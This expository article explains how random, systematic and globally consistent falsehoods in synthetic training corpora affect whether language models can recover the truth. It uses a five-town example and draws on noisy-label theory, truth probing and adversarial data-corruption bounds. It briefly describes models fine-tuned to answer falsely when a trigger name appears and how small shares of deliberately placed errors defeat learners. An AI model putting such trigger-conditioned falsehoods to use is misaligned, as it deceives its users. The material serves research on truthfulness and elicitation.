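# Random, systematic and globally consistent falsehoods in synthetic corpora

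## Generated corpora and three kinds of falsehood

A synthetic corpus is training text that a program generates from a known set of facts or rules. Researchers use such text to study language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. Because the programmer fixes the facts beforehand, they can label every sentence true or false and control how many sentences are false and in what way. The training text omits the labels, so researchers can test when a model recovers the truth from the sentences alone. This depends on how the falsehoods are organised as well as on how many there are. For the same number of falsehoods, recovering the truth is much easier when they are unrelated than when they fit together.

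Nobody has labelled every claim on the web as true or false, and for many claims nobody could. Even well-established facts make poor test material. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that modern training sets are so large that it is nearly impossible to estimate how often a model has seen any one fact. They therefore invented facts, for instance that something called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained existing models on ten paraphrases of each. A model that then names the right cure almost certainly learned it from those paraphrases.

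Other researchers build whole sets of facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses biographies of invented people, with 20 sentence templates per person for training and 5 more held back for testing, so that a right answer shows knowledge of the person and not memory of a sentence. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) starts from 2,000 such biographies and adds a second, contradictory one for 1,000 of the people. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes the structure of a real network of facts, gives everything in it a fictional name, and has simulated experts write paragraphs about it. Each expert is right about a fixed share of the network, and for the rest the program substitutes a wrong entity of the same type, such as one country for another. Each expert is therefore a source with its own rate and pattern of error.

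Researchers can also use the answer key to check methods for finding truth without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), for example, describes a way to fine-tune a model on labels that the model itself generated. Such methods might work on questions too hard for people to judge, but on those questions nobody can tell whether a method has found the truth or something that resembles it. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on political statements from a fact-checking site, each labeled for both accuracy and political stance. When the task was to judge accuracy, most of the methods sorted the statements by political stance instead. The researchers could see this only because they had kept the labels for scoring.

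### What next-word training rewards

During training, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines the penalty, or cross-entropy loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that did come next. Training adjusts the model to make the average penalty small, and the formula has no term for whether the text is true.

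What the formula does reward follows from a short calculation. Take one context, such as a question, that occurs many times in the corpus, and let p(a) be the fraction of those times that answer a follows it. If the model gives answer a the probability q(a), its average loss on that context is

−Σ p(a) log q(a) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The entropy, H(p), measures how varied the answers in the text are and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q), measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's frequencies. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. The model that minimises cross-entropy therefore reproduces the conditional frequency of each answer given the words before it.

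Suppose a question in a corpus is answered "north" half the time and "south" half the time. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 (in natural logarithms). A model that gives one answer 0.9 and the other 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20, whether the favoured answer is true or false. The default expectation is therefore an even split. Giving each answer the probability with which it appears in training is called frequency matching.

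Matching the frequency of answers in the corpus is only a model's default. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) lists enough data, a sufficiently expressive model and effective optimisation as requirements for convergence to the true conditional distribution. Because that distribution is conditional, the best prediction after the name of a reliable source differs from the best prediction after the name of an unreliable one. A new question has no frequency in the corpus to match, so the answer depends on how the model generalises, which is why the experiments are worth running.

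Still, the default describes real models fairly well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on cross-entropy naturally leaves a model calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match frequencies in the text. The paper also notes that models at this stage may replicate factual errors in their training data.

Frequency matching can also look like a preference for truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, observes that if the correct answer appears half the time and the errors take N equally likely forms, a frequency-matching model gives 0.5 to the correct answer and only 0.5/N to each error. The correct answer beats every single rival although the model has done nothing except reproduce proportions. (Krestnikov's own training runs, which set random errors against consistent ones, allow for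 this.)

Temperature is a setting used when a trained model generates text. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while one near 0 makes the model return its most probable answer almost every time. In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, the most probable word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1.

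### Five towns on a road

We will use a small invented example throughout. Five towns, Arden, Belmar, Corwen, Dunholt and Eskby, lie along a straight road, in that order from north to south. Their latitudes fall by one degree per town, from 54°N at Arden to 50°N at Eskby, and their average temperatures rise from 8 °C to 12 °C. The corpus contains many statements about directions ("Arden is north of Belmar"), latitudes and temperatures. It also contains some general sentences that connect these topics by stating that towns further north have higher latitudes and colder weather. Without those sentences, nothing would connect "north" to latitude or temperature, and a program could swap "north" and "south" everywhere without creating a contradiction.

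A random falsehood is a wrong answer that the program draws independently each time, so knowing one error doesn't help predict the next. In reports about the road, the program occasionally replaces a direction with one of the seven other compass points. One report puts Arden east of Belmar, and another puts it to the southwest.

A systematic falsehood comes from a fixed rule that gives the same wrong answer every time. The simplest such rule is a fixed inversion, where a source always gives the opposite of the true answer. Here the program swaps "north" and "south" in direction statements and changes nothing else. The swapped statements are consistent with one another: they place Arden south of Belmar, Belmar south of Corwen, and Arden south of Corwen. They contradict only the statements on other topics, which still give Arden a higher latitude and colder weather than Belmar or Corwen.

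A globally consistent falsehood, or false world, also removes that problem. The program swaps the directions, reverses the latitudes so that Arden lies at 50 degrees and Eskby at 54, and reverses the temperatures to match. The general sentences do not change and are still true of the new map. The corpus now describes a mirror image of the road and does not contradict itself.

| Version | Arden from Belmar | Latitudes of Arden and Belmar | Temperatures of Arden and Belmar | Where statements clash |
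|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | north | 54°, 53° | 8 °C, 9 °C | nowhere |
| Random | east, then southwest, then north | 54°, 53° | 8 °C, 9 °C | between one direction report and the next, and with the other topics |
| Systematic | south every time | 54°, 53° | 8 °C, 9 °C | between direction and the other topics |
| Globally consistent | south every time | 50°, 51° | 12 °C, 11 °C | nowhere |

If a corpus mixes documents about the true road with documents about its mirror image, the two sets contradict each other, but each is internally consistent. This symmetry is the reason to doubt that text alone is ever enough to distinguish a consistent false world from the real one.

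Any of the three kinds of falsehood can make up 5% of a corpus or 95%, so an experimenter can vary the share while holding the kind fixed. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) treats the share of true statements as an adjustable setting. Most of its results come from training text that is 99% true, while the test for telling true statements from false ones uses a set that is half true and half false.

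In some experiments, "coherent" errors are those that result when the program applies one wrong rule to every problem of a type. Such a rule is systematic, but it need not produce a globally consistent false world. For example, the swapped directions on the road are coherent in this sense but contradict the latitudes.

### Three senses of "recoverable"

Researchers who find that a model "recovers the truth" from a flawed corpus may mean that the model can compute the true answer, that it gives the true answer more probability than the alternatives, or that a procedure without labels can identify the true answer. One of these claims can easily be true when another is false.

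Suppose seven in ten direction statements about the road are swapped and the latitudes are left unchanged. A frequency-matching model asked where Arden lies from Belmar gives "south" a probability of 0.7, and at low temperature it answers "south" almost every time. But it may also have learned that Arden lies at 54 degrees and Belmar at 53, and that higher latitudes are further north. A model that can combine these facts can compute the true answer, even though it gives the false one a higher probability.

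Trained models show the same split. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, built a corpus of arithmetic in which every operator has a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator's true meaning might be addition and its false meaning subtraction, so that applying it to 3 and 2 gives either 5 or 1. Some sources mostly use the true meanings and others mostly the false ones. The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to extract each answer just before the model produced its own. For the least truthful of four test sources, on an operator the model had never seen that source use, the probes found the true answer 93% of the time and the false answer 96% of the time. Control probes, which looked for the result of an unrelated operation, scored 48% and 25%. So the model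 seems to compute both answers and then pick one according to the source. The setup favours this result, though, because each equation begins with the name of its source and the true and false answers are equally easy to compute.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, found something similar after fine-tuning models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. On a standard score for separating true statements from false ones, their best probe recovered 89% of the gap between contexts where the model was truthful and those where it was not. The result supports the claim that the model can compute the truth, but it does not give a way of finding the truth without labels, because the probe learned from examples whose answers somebody already knew.

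"More probability than its rivals" can mean more than any single rival or more than all of them combined. If the program replaces the direction in half of all direction statements with a random wrong one, "north" has a probability of 0.5 and each of the seven wrong directions about 0.07. The truth is then far more probable than any one wrong direction, but only as probable as all seven together. At temperature 1 the model is right half the time, and near 0 it is right almost always. However, training did not reward always giving the most probable answer. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) notes that a fixed answer has infinite cross-entropy on text whose answers vary, because it gives zero probability to words that do occur. If the program instead replaces half of the directions with their opposites, "north" and "south" each have a probability of 0.5 and remain equally probable at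 any temperature.

The form of the question can matter as much as the proportions. Davidson and colleagues taught models an invented fact, then trained them further on a different answer. The models gave the new answer when they had to produce one, but when they had to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, they accepted the new one and often the old one too. Reports that a model prefers some answer should therefore include how the question was asked.

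Finding the truth without labels requires more than a model that favours it. Suppose 70% of the documents in one corpus describe the true road and 30% describe its mirror image, while a second corpus has the reverse proportions. A model trained on the first corpus gives the true answer, "north", a probability of 0.7, and a model trained on the second gives "south" the same probability. Someone who has only one of these models and no answer key cannot tell which corpus it was trained on, and so cannot know whether its favourite answer is true.

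Some of the label-free methods that Canavan and colleagues tested have the same gap. They search a model's internal activity for a direction that separates a "yes" to each claim from a "no", but the search doesn't determine which end of that direction means "true". For the fully unsupervised methods, the researchers chose the end that agreed better with the known labels. This choice adds one small piece of outside information, which on the road would be enough to choose between the map and its mirror image.

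A procedure can also find the truth where the model's preference is wrong. In the corpus with seven in ten directions swapped, a program that compares topics would find that most direction statements disagree with the latitudes and the temperatures. If it assumes that the errors lie in as few topics as possible, it will reject the swapped directions and answer "north", even though the model prefers "south". This result depends heavily on that assumption, because a disagreement between topics doesn't show which of them is wrong. On a corpus that describes only the mirror-image road, the same program finds no disagreement and leaves "south" in place.

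## Random falsehoods and how a learner averages them out

Random errors rarely agree with one another, and a learner can use this in two ways. When many sources answer the same question, the learner can favour the most common answer. When one rule produces the right answers to many questions, the learner can favour the rule that fits the most answers, even if each question comes up only once.

### When the truth is the most common answer

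Suppose many sources answer the same question and each is right with probability c. On average, a fraction 1 − c of the answers are wrong. If a share q of those errors falls on the most popular wrong answer, that answer makes up (1 − c)q of the total. The truth is therefore the most common answer when

c > (1 − c)q, which is the same as c > q/(1 + q).

If 100 sources are each right 20% of the time and their errors are spread evenly over 50 wrong answers, the truth gets about 20 votes and each wrong answer gets an average of 1.6. Chance makes the wrong answers' totals uneven, but the largest is usually only about five. With many more sources, the truth would lead even if each source were right only 3% of the time, because q is only 1/50 here.

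As the number of votes grows, the chance that the correct answer gets more votes than a given wrong one approaches 1 if the correct answer is more probable and 0 if it is less probable. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof of this for answers drawn independently from a model, and the same reasoning applies to independent sources.

How accurate sources must be therefore depends heavily on how their errors are distributed. On the road with five towns, a report of a direction can be wrong in seven ways. If all seven are equally likely, the correct direction gets the most votes once sources are right more than 12.5% of the time. If half of all errors are "northeast", an easy mistake for "north", sources have to be right more than a third of the time. At 20% accuracy, "north" would get 20 votes in 100 and "northeast" would get 40.

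When a question has only two possible answers, such as "north" and "south" or "true" and "false", every error gives the same wrong answer. Then q is 1, and a learner recovers the truth only if more than half of the answers in the corpus are correct.

A frequency-matching model's probabilities reflect the result of such a vote. In the example with 100 sources, it gives the truth a probability of 0.2 and each of the 50 rivals 0.016. At temperature 1 it is right 20% of the time, no better than a single source. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. The squares are 0.04 for the truth and 0.0128 for the rivals combined, so the model is right 76% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25 it is right 99.8% of the time. Lowering the temperature helps here only because the truth was already more probable than any single rival. If there are two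 answers and the truth has a probability of 0.4, lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces that to 0.31.

### Models that outperform their sources

The clearest tests of this idea began with chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict the next character in transcripts of games from the website Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The transcripts included no ratings, and the researchers never gave the models the rules of chess. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The researchers call it transcendence when a model outperforms every source it learned from.

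They also prove that, in a simple setting, transcendence requires a low temperature. Suppose each player is equally likely to supply the move in any position. A model that fits the data perfectly then gives each move the average of the players' probabilities. Its expected score is the average of theirs, which cannot be higher than the best player's. Near temperature 0, the model instead plays the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote. If weak players blunder in different ways, no single blunder gets as many votes as the good move.

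The model trained on players rated up to 1000 chose the move that the chess engine Stockfish rated best 22.6% of the time at temperature 1 and 29.6% at temperature 0.001. Most of the improvement came from large gains in a small number of positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not transcend. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training data was not varied enough, and they found that moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. Stronger players may share more of their mistakes, which would raise q in the condition above. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three models. Chess is also an imperfect case of voting, since most middle-game positions occur only once in the data. In those positions, the model has to generalize from similar ones.

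Abreu and colleagues tested the idea on facts, where each question gets many answers. Their fictional network has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts, and they drew each simulated expert's errors independently. They then fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 10 million paragraphs by these experts.

With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The model had the information needed to beat the experts in both cases, but sampling at temperature 1 also reproduced their errors.

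More text cannot make up for having too few experts. The program draws each expert's errors once and repeats them in everything that expert writes, so further paragraphs by the same expert add no independent votes. With five experts who each know 20% of the facts, the chance that none of them knows a given fact is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues prove that a single source is enough for transcendence if it makes a new random error each time, because its errors split the vote.

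### When experts write mostly about what they know

People who know little about a subject often share the same misconception, which can make a false answer the most common one. Large groups of sources with correlated errors make this worse. Abreu and colleagues therefore tried another setting, called skill selection. A model may still do well if the people who know a subject are the ones who write about it.

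They divided the network into 5,000 clusters of related facts and gave each expert a separate accuracy, s, on each cluster. An expert writes down a fact with probability αs + (1 − α), where α controls how closely experts keep to their own subjects. At α = 1, an expert who is 90% accurate on a cluster writes down 90% of its facts, and one who is 1% accurate writes down 1%. At α = 0.8, the same two experts write down 92% and about 21%.

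The researchers varied α between 0.8 and 1, with experts who knew on average only 1% or 10% of the network. With enough experts, the model reached nearly perfect accuracy in both cases, and accuracy rose with α. They also prove that, without lowering the temperature, a model can beat both of two experts only if the expert who is better on a question also tends to write about it more often. Specialisation raises the share of true statements in the text, which leaves fewer errors for a low temperature to remove.

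A small calculation shows how this could overcome a shared misconception. Suppose ten experts are 90% accurate on a cluster, another 90 are 1% accurate, and everyone who is wrong about a fact gives the same wrong answer. At α = 1, the text contains on average about 8.1 true statements of the fact and 1.8 false ones, because the 90 hardly write about it. At α = 0.8, the 90 write enough that false statements outnumber true ones by about 19 to 8. Overcoming shared errors therefore requires strong specialisation. The experiment is a weaker test because the program, as the paper describes it, still replaces each expert's facts separately and has no step that gives several experts the same wrong answer.

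### One rule behind many questions

Voting needs several answers to the same question. If a rule connects the questions, a learner doesn't need that repetition, because each answer is evidence about the rule. A thousand different addition problems, each answered once and some of them wrongly, still fit addition better than they fit any other rule.

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) developed the classical theory of learning from randomly wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past inspections. The results are occasionally wrong because an inspection misses contraband or someone has hidden it in an innocent traveller's bag. In their model, called random classification noise, each label is wrong with the same probability e, independently of the others. The learner picks the rule from a list of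 candidates that disagrees with the fewest labels.

This works for any e below one half. Suppose a candidate rule is wrong in a fraction d of cases. It disagrees with a label either because the rule is wrong and the label right, or because the rule is right and the label wrong. The total rate of disagreement is

d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e = e + d(1 − 2e).

The true rule has d = 0 and disagrees with a fraction e of the labels. Every other rule has a disagreement rate that is higher by d(1 − 2e). Random noise therefore leaves the expected ranking of the rules unchanged, as Diochnos (2026) points out in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, but it narrows the gaps between their disagreement rates. When 40% of labels are wrong, a rule that errs in 10% of cases disagrees with 42% of the labels, compared with 40% for the true rule.

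Detecting a small gap takes many examples, roughly in proportion to one over the square of the gap. This is where the factor 1/(1 − 2e)² in the theorem comes from. For N candidate rules, a permitted error of ε and a permitted chance of failure of δ, it is enough to have

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2e)²)

examples. The following figures are for 1,000 candidate rules, a permitted error of 10% and a 1% chance of failure.

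| Wrong labels | 1/(1 − 2e)² | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 3,800 |
| 25% | 4 | 9,800 |
| 40% | 25 | 61,000 |
| 45% | 100 | 244,000 |
| 49% | 2,500 | 6.1 million |

When the error rate e is exactly 50%, every rule disagrees with about half the labels, so the data contains no information about which rule is true. Above 50%, the best fit is the opposite of the true rule. The learner doesn't need to be given e, because it can estimate e from the lowest rate of disagreement among the rules. But it does have to assume that e is below 50%, and the data can't confirm this if the list includes the opposite of every rule.

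If some questions attract more errors than others, a learner can favor a false rule even when fewer than half the labels are wrong overall. Angluin and Laird give an example with two kinds of case, both of which should get a "yes". The first kind makes up 10% of the data and is mislabeled 60% of the time, while the second makes up 90% and is mislabeled 48% of the time. The true rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. A rule that says "no" to the first kind disagrees with only 47.2%, so it fits the data better than the true rule.

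Deliberately placed errors can do far more damage. Diochnos retells a proof by Kearns and Li about an adversary who can tamper with a fixed share of examples, changing the question as well as the label. Suppose two candidate rules differ only on one kind of case, which makes up 10% of the data. The adversary uses every opportunity to show that case with the wrong label. With one example in eleven to tamper with, the case appears equally often with each label, and no method can tell which rule is true. So carefully placed errors in about 9% of examples can defeat a learner that could cope with random errors in 45%, given enough data. But if chance selects the examples and the adversary can only choose whether to flip their labels, learning requires no more data than under random noise.

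These theorems concern how much information the data holds, and finding the best rule is a separate problem. Angluin and Laird show that minimising disagreements can be computationally infeasible even for a very simple family of rules, though they give an efficient method for a different, important family. Experiments are needed to determine whether a neural network trained in the usual way finds the rule.

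### Networks that learn the rule and memorise the errors

Researchers often use modular addition to study this. Addition modulo 113, for example, keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Every problem has one right answer and 112 wrong ones, so a network that answers new problems correctly has almost certainly learned the rule.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained small networks on half of all possible problems in tasks of this kind, replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. Without any measure to discourage memorisation, the networks reproduced the wrong answers in their training data but still solved nearly all the new problems. When the researchers added enough weight decay, which penalises large connection strengths, the networks stopped reproducing the wrong answers. Their accuracy on the training data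 levelled off near 65%, because they gave the true answer even where the training answer was wrong.

The researchers could partly separate the two abilities. The neurons that did the arithmetic had connection strengths that rose and fell in a regular wave across the numbers. When the researchers removed the least wave-like neurons, the network reproduced fewer of the wrong answers and still did well on new problems. But when the share of wrong answers was very high, or the training data very small, the networks memorised everything and could only guess at new problems.

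Some failures of this sort may lie in a network's output rather than in what it has learned. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the training answers wrong. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible problems, so at 80% only about 1,280 of the training answers are right. The other 5,100 or so are spread evenly over the 112 other possible answers, so a rival rule such as "add the numbers, then add one more" fits only about 46 of them. Addition still fits far more answers than any such rival, even though each problem has only one answer in the training data.

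The networks' raw answers to new problems were poor at this level of noise. To find out whether the rule was there anyway, Liu and Lu used what mathematicians already knew about how a network can do modular addition. It can treat each number as an angle on a circle with 113 equal steps. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and passing the top of the circle takes care of the remainder. In such a network, the strengths of each neuron's connections trace cosine waves across the numbers from 0 to 112. Multiplying two cosines produces a cosine of the summed angle:

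cos A · cos B = ½ cos(A + B) + ½ cos(A − B).

The first term peaks at the right answer. When neurons with many frequencies add their outputs, the peaks line up there and largely cancel elsewhere.

Liu and Lu therefore filtered the trained networks by frequency. For each neuron, they split the outgoing connection strengths into waves and kept only the strongest wave's frequency in both the outgoing and incoming connections. The filtered network solved new problems almost perfectly, even after training with 80% wrong answers. A second network, made from what the filter removed, mostly reproduced the memorised errors. The original network could thus compute the true answer without making it the most probable output. Lowering the temperature would not have helped, because they already counted only each network's most probable answer.

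The filter works because the researchers knew what form the solution would take. They also tried a more general method, which keeps only the neurons that can affect the output most. This improved the answers much less, even though it used correctly answered problems to decide how many neurons to keep. The rule seems to be spread across many neurons that also store errors. On a transformer, the type of network behind language models, a version of the frequency filter raised accuracy on new problems from 76.8% to 87.8%.

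Stopping training early is not a simple fix either, because the networks memorised wrong answers slightly faster than right ones at the start, at least when every training step used all the data. But once the networks were big enough to memorise all the errors, larger ones generally did better on new problems, perhaps because they had room for both the errors and the rule.

Networks trained on images, where no neat formula describes the solution, show a similar pattern. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers on data with many randomly changed labels until most of them fitted those labels almost perfectly. They built a simple probe for each layer, which assigns a new image to the class whose typical pattern of activity is closest. Although the probes learned those patterns from the same corrupted labels,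 in nearly every case the probe for at least one layer was more accurate than the network itself. In the best case for one standard network, it was more than twice as accurate. A user without any correct labels would still have to work out which layer to read.

The gain can be much smaller for models trained on text, even when errors are random. Krestnikov trained an 86-million-parameter model on a corpus that gave each problem one correct and one corrupted solution. The model assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, compared with the 50% that frequency matching would have produced.

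## Fixed inversions and wrong rules applied every time

Averaging removes random errors because they scatter over many answers, but it can't correct a source that makes the same mistake every time. Such a source can still be more useful than one that errs at random. If a source answers every yes-or-no question wrongly, a reader who knows this can get the right answers by reversing them.

### How much a liar's answers are worth

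Information theory puts a number on this. Treat the source as a channel that takes in the true answer and delivers a reported one, which is wrong with probability e. If the errors are independent and affect "yes" and "no" equally, the most that one answer can reveal about the truth is the channel's capacity,

1 − H(e) bits, where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

H(e) measures the reader's uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong. It is zero when the source is always right or always wrong.

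| Wrong answers | H(e) | Capacity per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| 50% | 1 | 0 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0 | 1 bit |

A perfect liar therefore carries as much information as a perfect truth-teller, and the worthless source is the one that flips a coin.

These figures assume that the reader knows e. A reader who knows only that the source is either always right or always wrong needs one more bit, whether to flip the answers, however large the corpus is. After 1,000 answers from such a source, the correct answers must be either the reported ones or their exact opposites, whereas 1,000 answers chosen by coin flip leave all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities open.

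When a question has more than two possible answers, a wrong answer that follows a fixed rule carries much more information than one chosen at random. Suppose the true answer is equally likely to be any of the eight compass directions. A source that always reports one of the seven wrong directions at random rules out only the direction it reports, which provides 0.19 of a possible 3 bits. A source that always turns the true direction clockwise by the same angle provides all 3 bits, and the reader needs to know only the angle to recover the true direction.

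### Why the source cannot vouch for itself

A source that inverts every answer also inverts its answers about itself. If it is asked whether its answers are correct, the true answer is no, so it answers yes, just as a truthful source would.

The other statements in the corpus don't help either. On the road with five towns, the swapped directions are as consistent with each other as the true ones, so a reader who has only these statements can work out the order of the towns but not which end is north.

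The one exception is that a source that reverses every answer will be wrong on questions the reader can settle by logic. For example, it will report that Arden is north of itself. Swapping only the words "north" and "south" doesn't produce this error.

Adding more sources does not fix the problem. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often individual observers make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the true response. In its model, each question has a hidden true answer and each observer has fixed error rates. The key assumption is that observers err independently, given the true answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplification of reality, but says it has been widely used to combine the answers of many workers.

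In the simplest version, a share π of the questions has the true answer "yes", and source i is right with probability pᵢ. The probability that three sources all say "yes" is

π p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − π)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃).

Replacing π by 1 − π and every pᵢ by 1 − pᵢ swaps the two terms and leaves the sum unchanged. The probability is 0.305 both with π = 0.6 and accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, and with π = 0.4 and accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%. The same is true of every other pattern of answers, so both descriptions give the whole dataset the same likelihood.

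The answers determine nearly everything else. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if wᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, sources i and j agree on a fraction ½ + ½wᵢwⱼ of the questions. In the example, sources 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. These rates give w₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so w₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, and source 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. Choosing the sign of w₁ fixes the accuracy of the other two sources, and this one bit is all that is missing for the whole group, however many sources it contains.

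Statisticians call this label switching, and it gets worse with more classes. In *Categorising the World into Local Climate Zones* (2023), experts sorted satellite images into 17 kinds of zone, and the fitted model returned 17 unnamed classes, which can be matched to the 17 names in about 356 trillion ways. The researchers matched them using the experts' votes, which makes sense only if the votes are mostly right.

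### A true/false split without a sign

The same gap appears in a method for reading truth from a language model's internal activity. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels. They turned each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no", and recorded the model's activity on both. From each recording they subtracted the average for its group, so that the words "yes" and "no" no longer set the groups apart. They then trained a small probe to give the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising the average of

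[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The squared difference is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The minimum penalizes a probe that gives everything a probability of 0.5. But a probe that gives a pair 0.98 and 0.02 has the same loss as one that gives it 0.02 and 0.98, so the search can find the split between true and false statements, but the loss does not determine which side is true.

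Averaged over ten datasets and five models, Burns and colleagues' method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. They scored their method's predictions on each test set both as given and with every answer flipped, then kept the higher accuracy. This scoring requires the correct labels, and it means no probe can score below 50%.

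They also suggest a way to find the sign without labels. If the probe puts two statements on opposite sides, one is true and the other false. Joining them with "and" gives a false statement, so the side where the probe puts the combined statement is the false side. This works because swapping true and false would turn "and" into "or". The researchers say the method is possible in principle if the model tracks the truth of combined statements. Even then, it would identify only what the model treats as true, because a model that had learned the swapped directions could still handle "and" correctly.

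The split may also reflect something other than truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once the search has removed the difference in wording, the most prominent remaining difference is not necessarily knowledge.

### What supplies the missing bit

Statements on other topics can supply it. On the half-inverted road, where the program swapped only the directions, the direction statements put the five towns in exactly the reverse of their order by latitude. Two unrelated orderings of five towns would be exact opposites only one time in 120, so this looks like an inversion rather than noise.

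To decide which topic is inverted, the reader still has to assume that as few topics as possible are inverted. The temperatures agree with the latitudes, so this assumption favors rejecting the directions, which requires one reversal instead of two. The assumption would give the wrong answer if the program had reversed both the directions and the temperatures and left only the latitudes true.

Researchers who combine the answers of many workers usually rely on an assumption to tell the true answers from their inversion. Shah and Zhou (2014), in *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation*, list the usual assumptions for yes-or-no questions: that every worker, the average worker, or one particular worker is right at least half the time. *Snorkel* (2017), which describes a system for combining many rough labelling rules, gives an error bound that shrinks as rules are added,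 but only if their average accuracy is above one half.

Sometimes the assumption is built into the starting point of the calculation. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) started its search from error rates at which most annotators are right, and the search stayed near that solution. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) starts the same way and warns that without such an assumption, two classes could be completely swapped.

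The assumption is reasonable for paid workers. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) cites evidence that workers on crowdsourcing platforms give random answers at worst and do not work against the task. But in a synthetic corpus, the programmer can break the assumption by changing one setting, and the method would then return the opposite of the truth with the same confidence.

With trusted labels, we can test whether a source is mostly right or mostly wrong instead of assuming it. If the source is always right or always wrong, one question with a known answer is enough. If it is right either 90% or 10% of the time, one label identifies which with 90% accuracy, and a majority of three does so with 97% accuracy. If it is right either 55% or 45% of the time, reaching 95% accuracy takes about 270 labels. This is still few compared with the size of a large corpus, because the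 labels are only needed to tell whether the source is mostly right or mostly wrong.

### Errors that an adversary chooses

A fixed inverter can be wrong about everything and still leave the reader one bit short of the truth. An adversary who chooses each error separately needs far fewer of them. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner whose examples each have a probability η of falling into an adversary's hands. The adversary knows the true rule and everything the learner has seen. For nearly any family of rules, they proved, no method can guarantee an error rate below ε unless

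η < ε/(1 + ε).

The one-in-eleven adversary from the previous section is the case ε = 10%, and the same argument works for any ε. If two candidate rules differ only on cases that occur with probability ε, correctly labelled examples of those cases make up a fraction (1 − η)ε of the data, and the adversary's mislabelled ones make up a fraction η. The two fractions are equal when η = ε/(1 + ε), which is the bound. An adversary who can corrupt a larger fraction of the data can leave the excess uncorrupted.

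A learner that must reach 99% accuracy can therefore tolerate just under 1% malicious errors, whereas Angluin and Laird showed that it can tolerate random label errors at any rate below 50%. More data doesn't help at the malicious-error bound, because every new example comes from the same ambiguous mixture. Learning is possible just below the bound, but *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that the number of examples required grows without limit as the noise approaches it.

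*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares Kearns and Li's adversary, which can corrupt only examples selected by chance, with a "nasty" one that sees all the data and then chooses which examples to corrupt. If a method has to work for any mix of questions, efficient learning is possible against both adversaries at essentially the same noise rates. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the tolerable rates can differ by any factor when the mix is fixed in advance.

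Contradictions help with that second result. When the same question appears with both answers, at least one must have come from the adversary, which gives the learner some information about how the adversary works. A method that ignores contradictory pairs loses this information.

### Networks trained on structured errors

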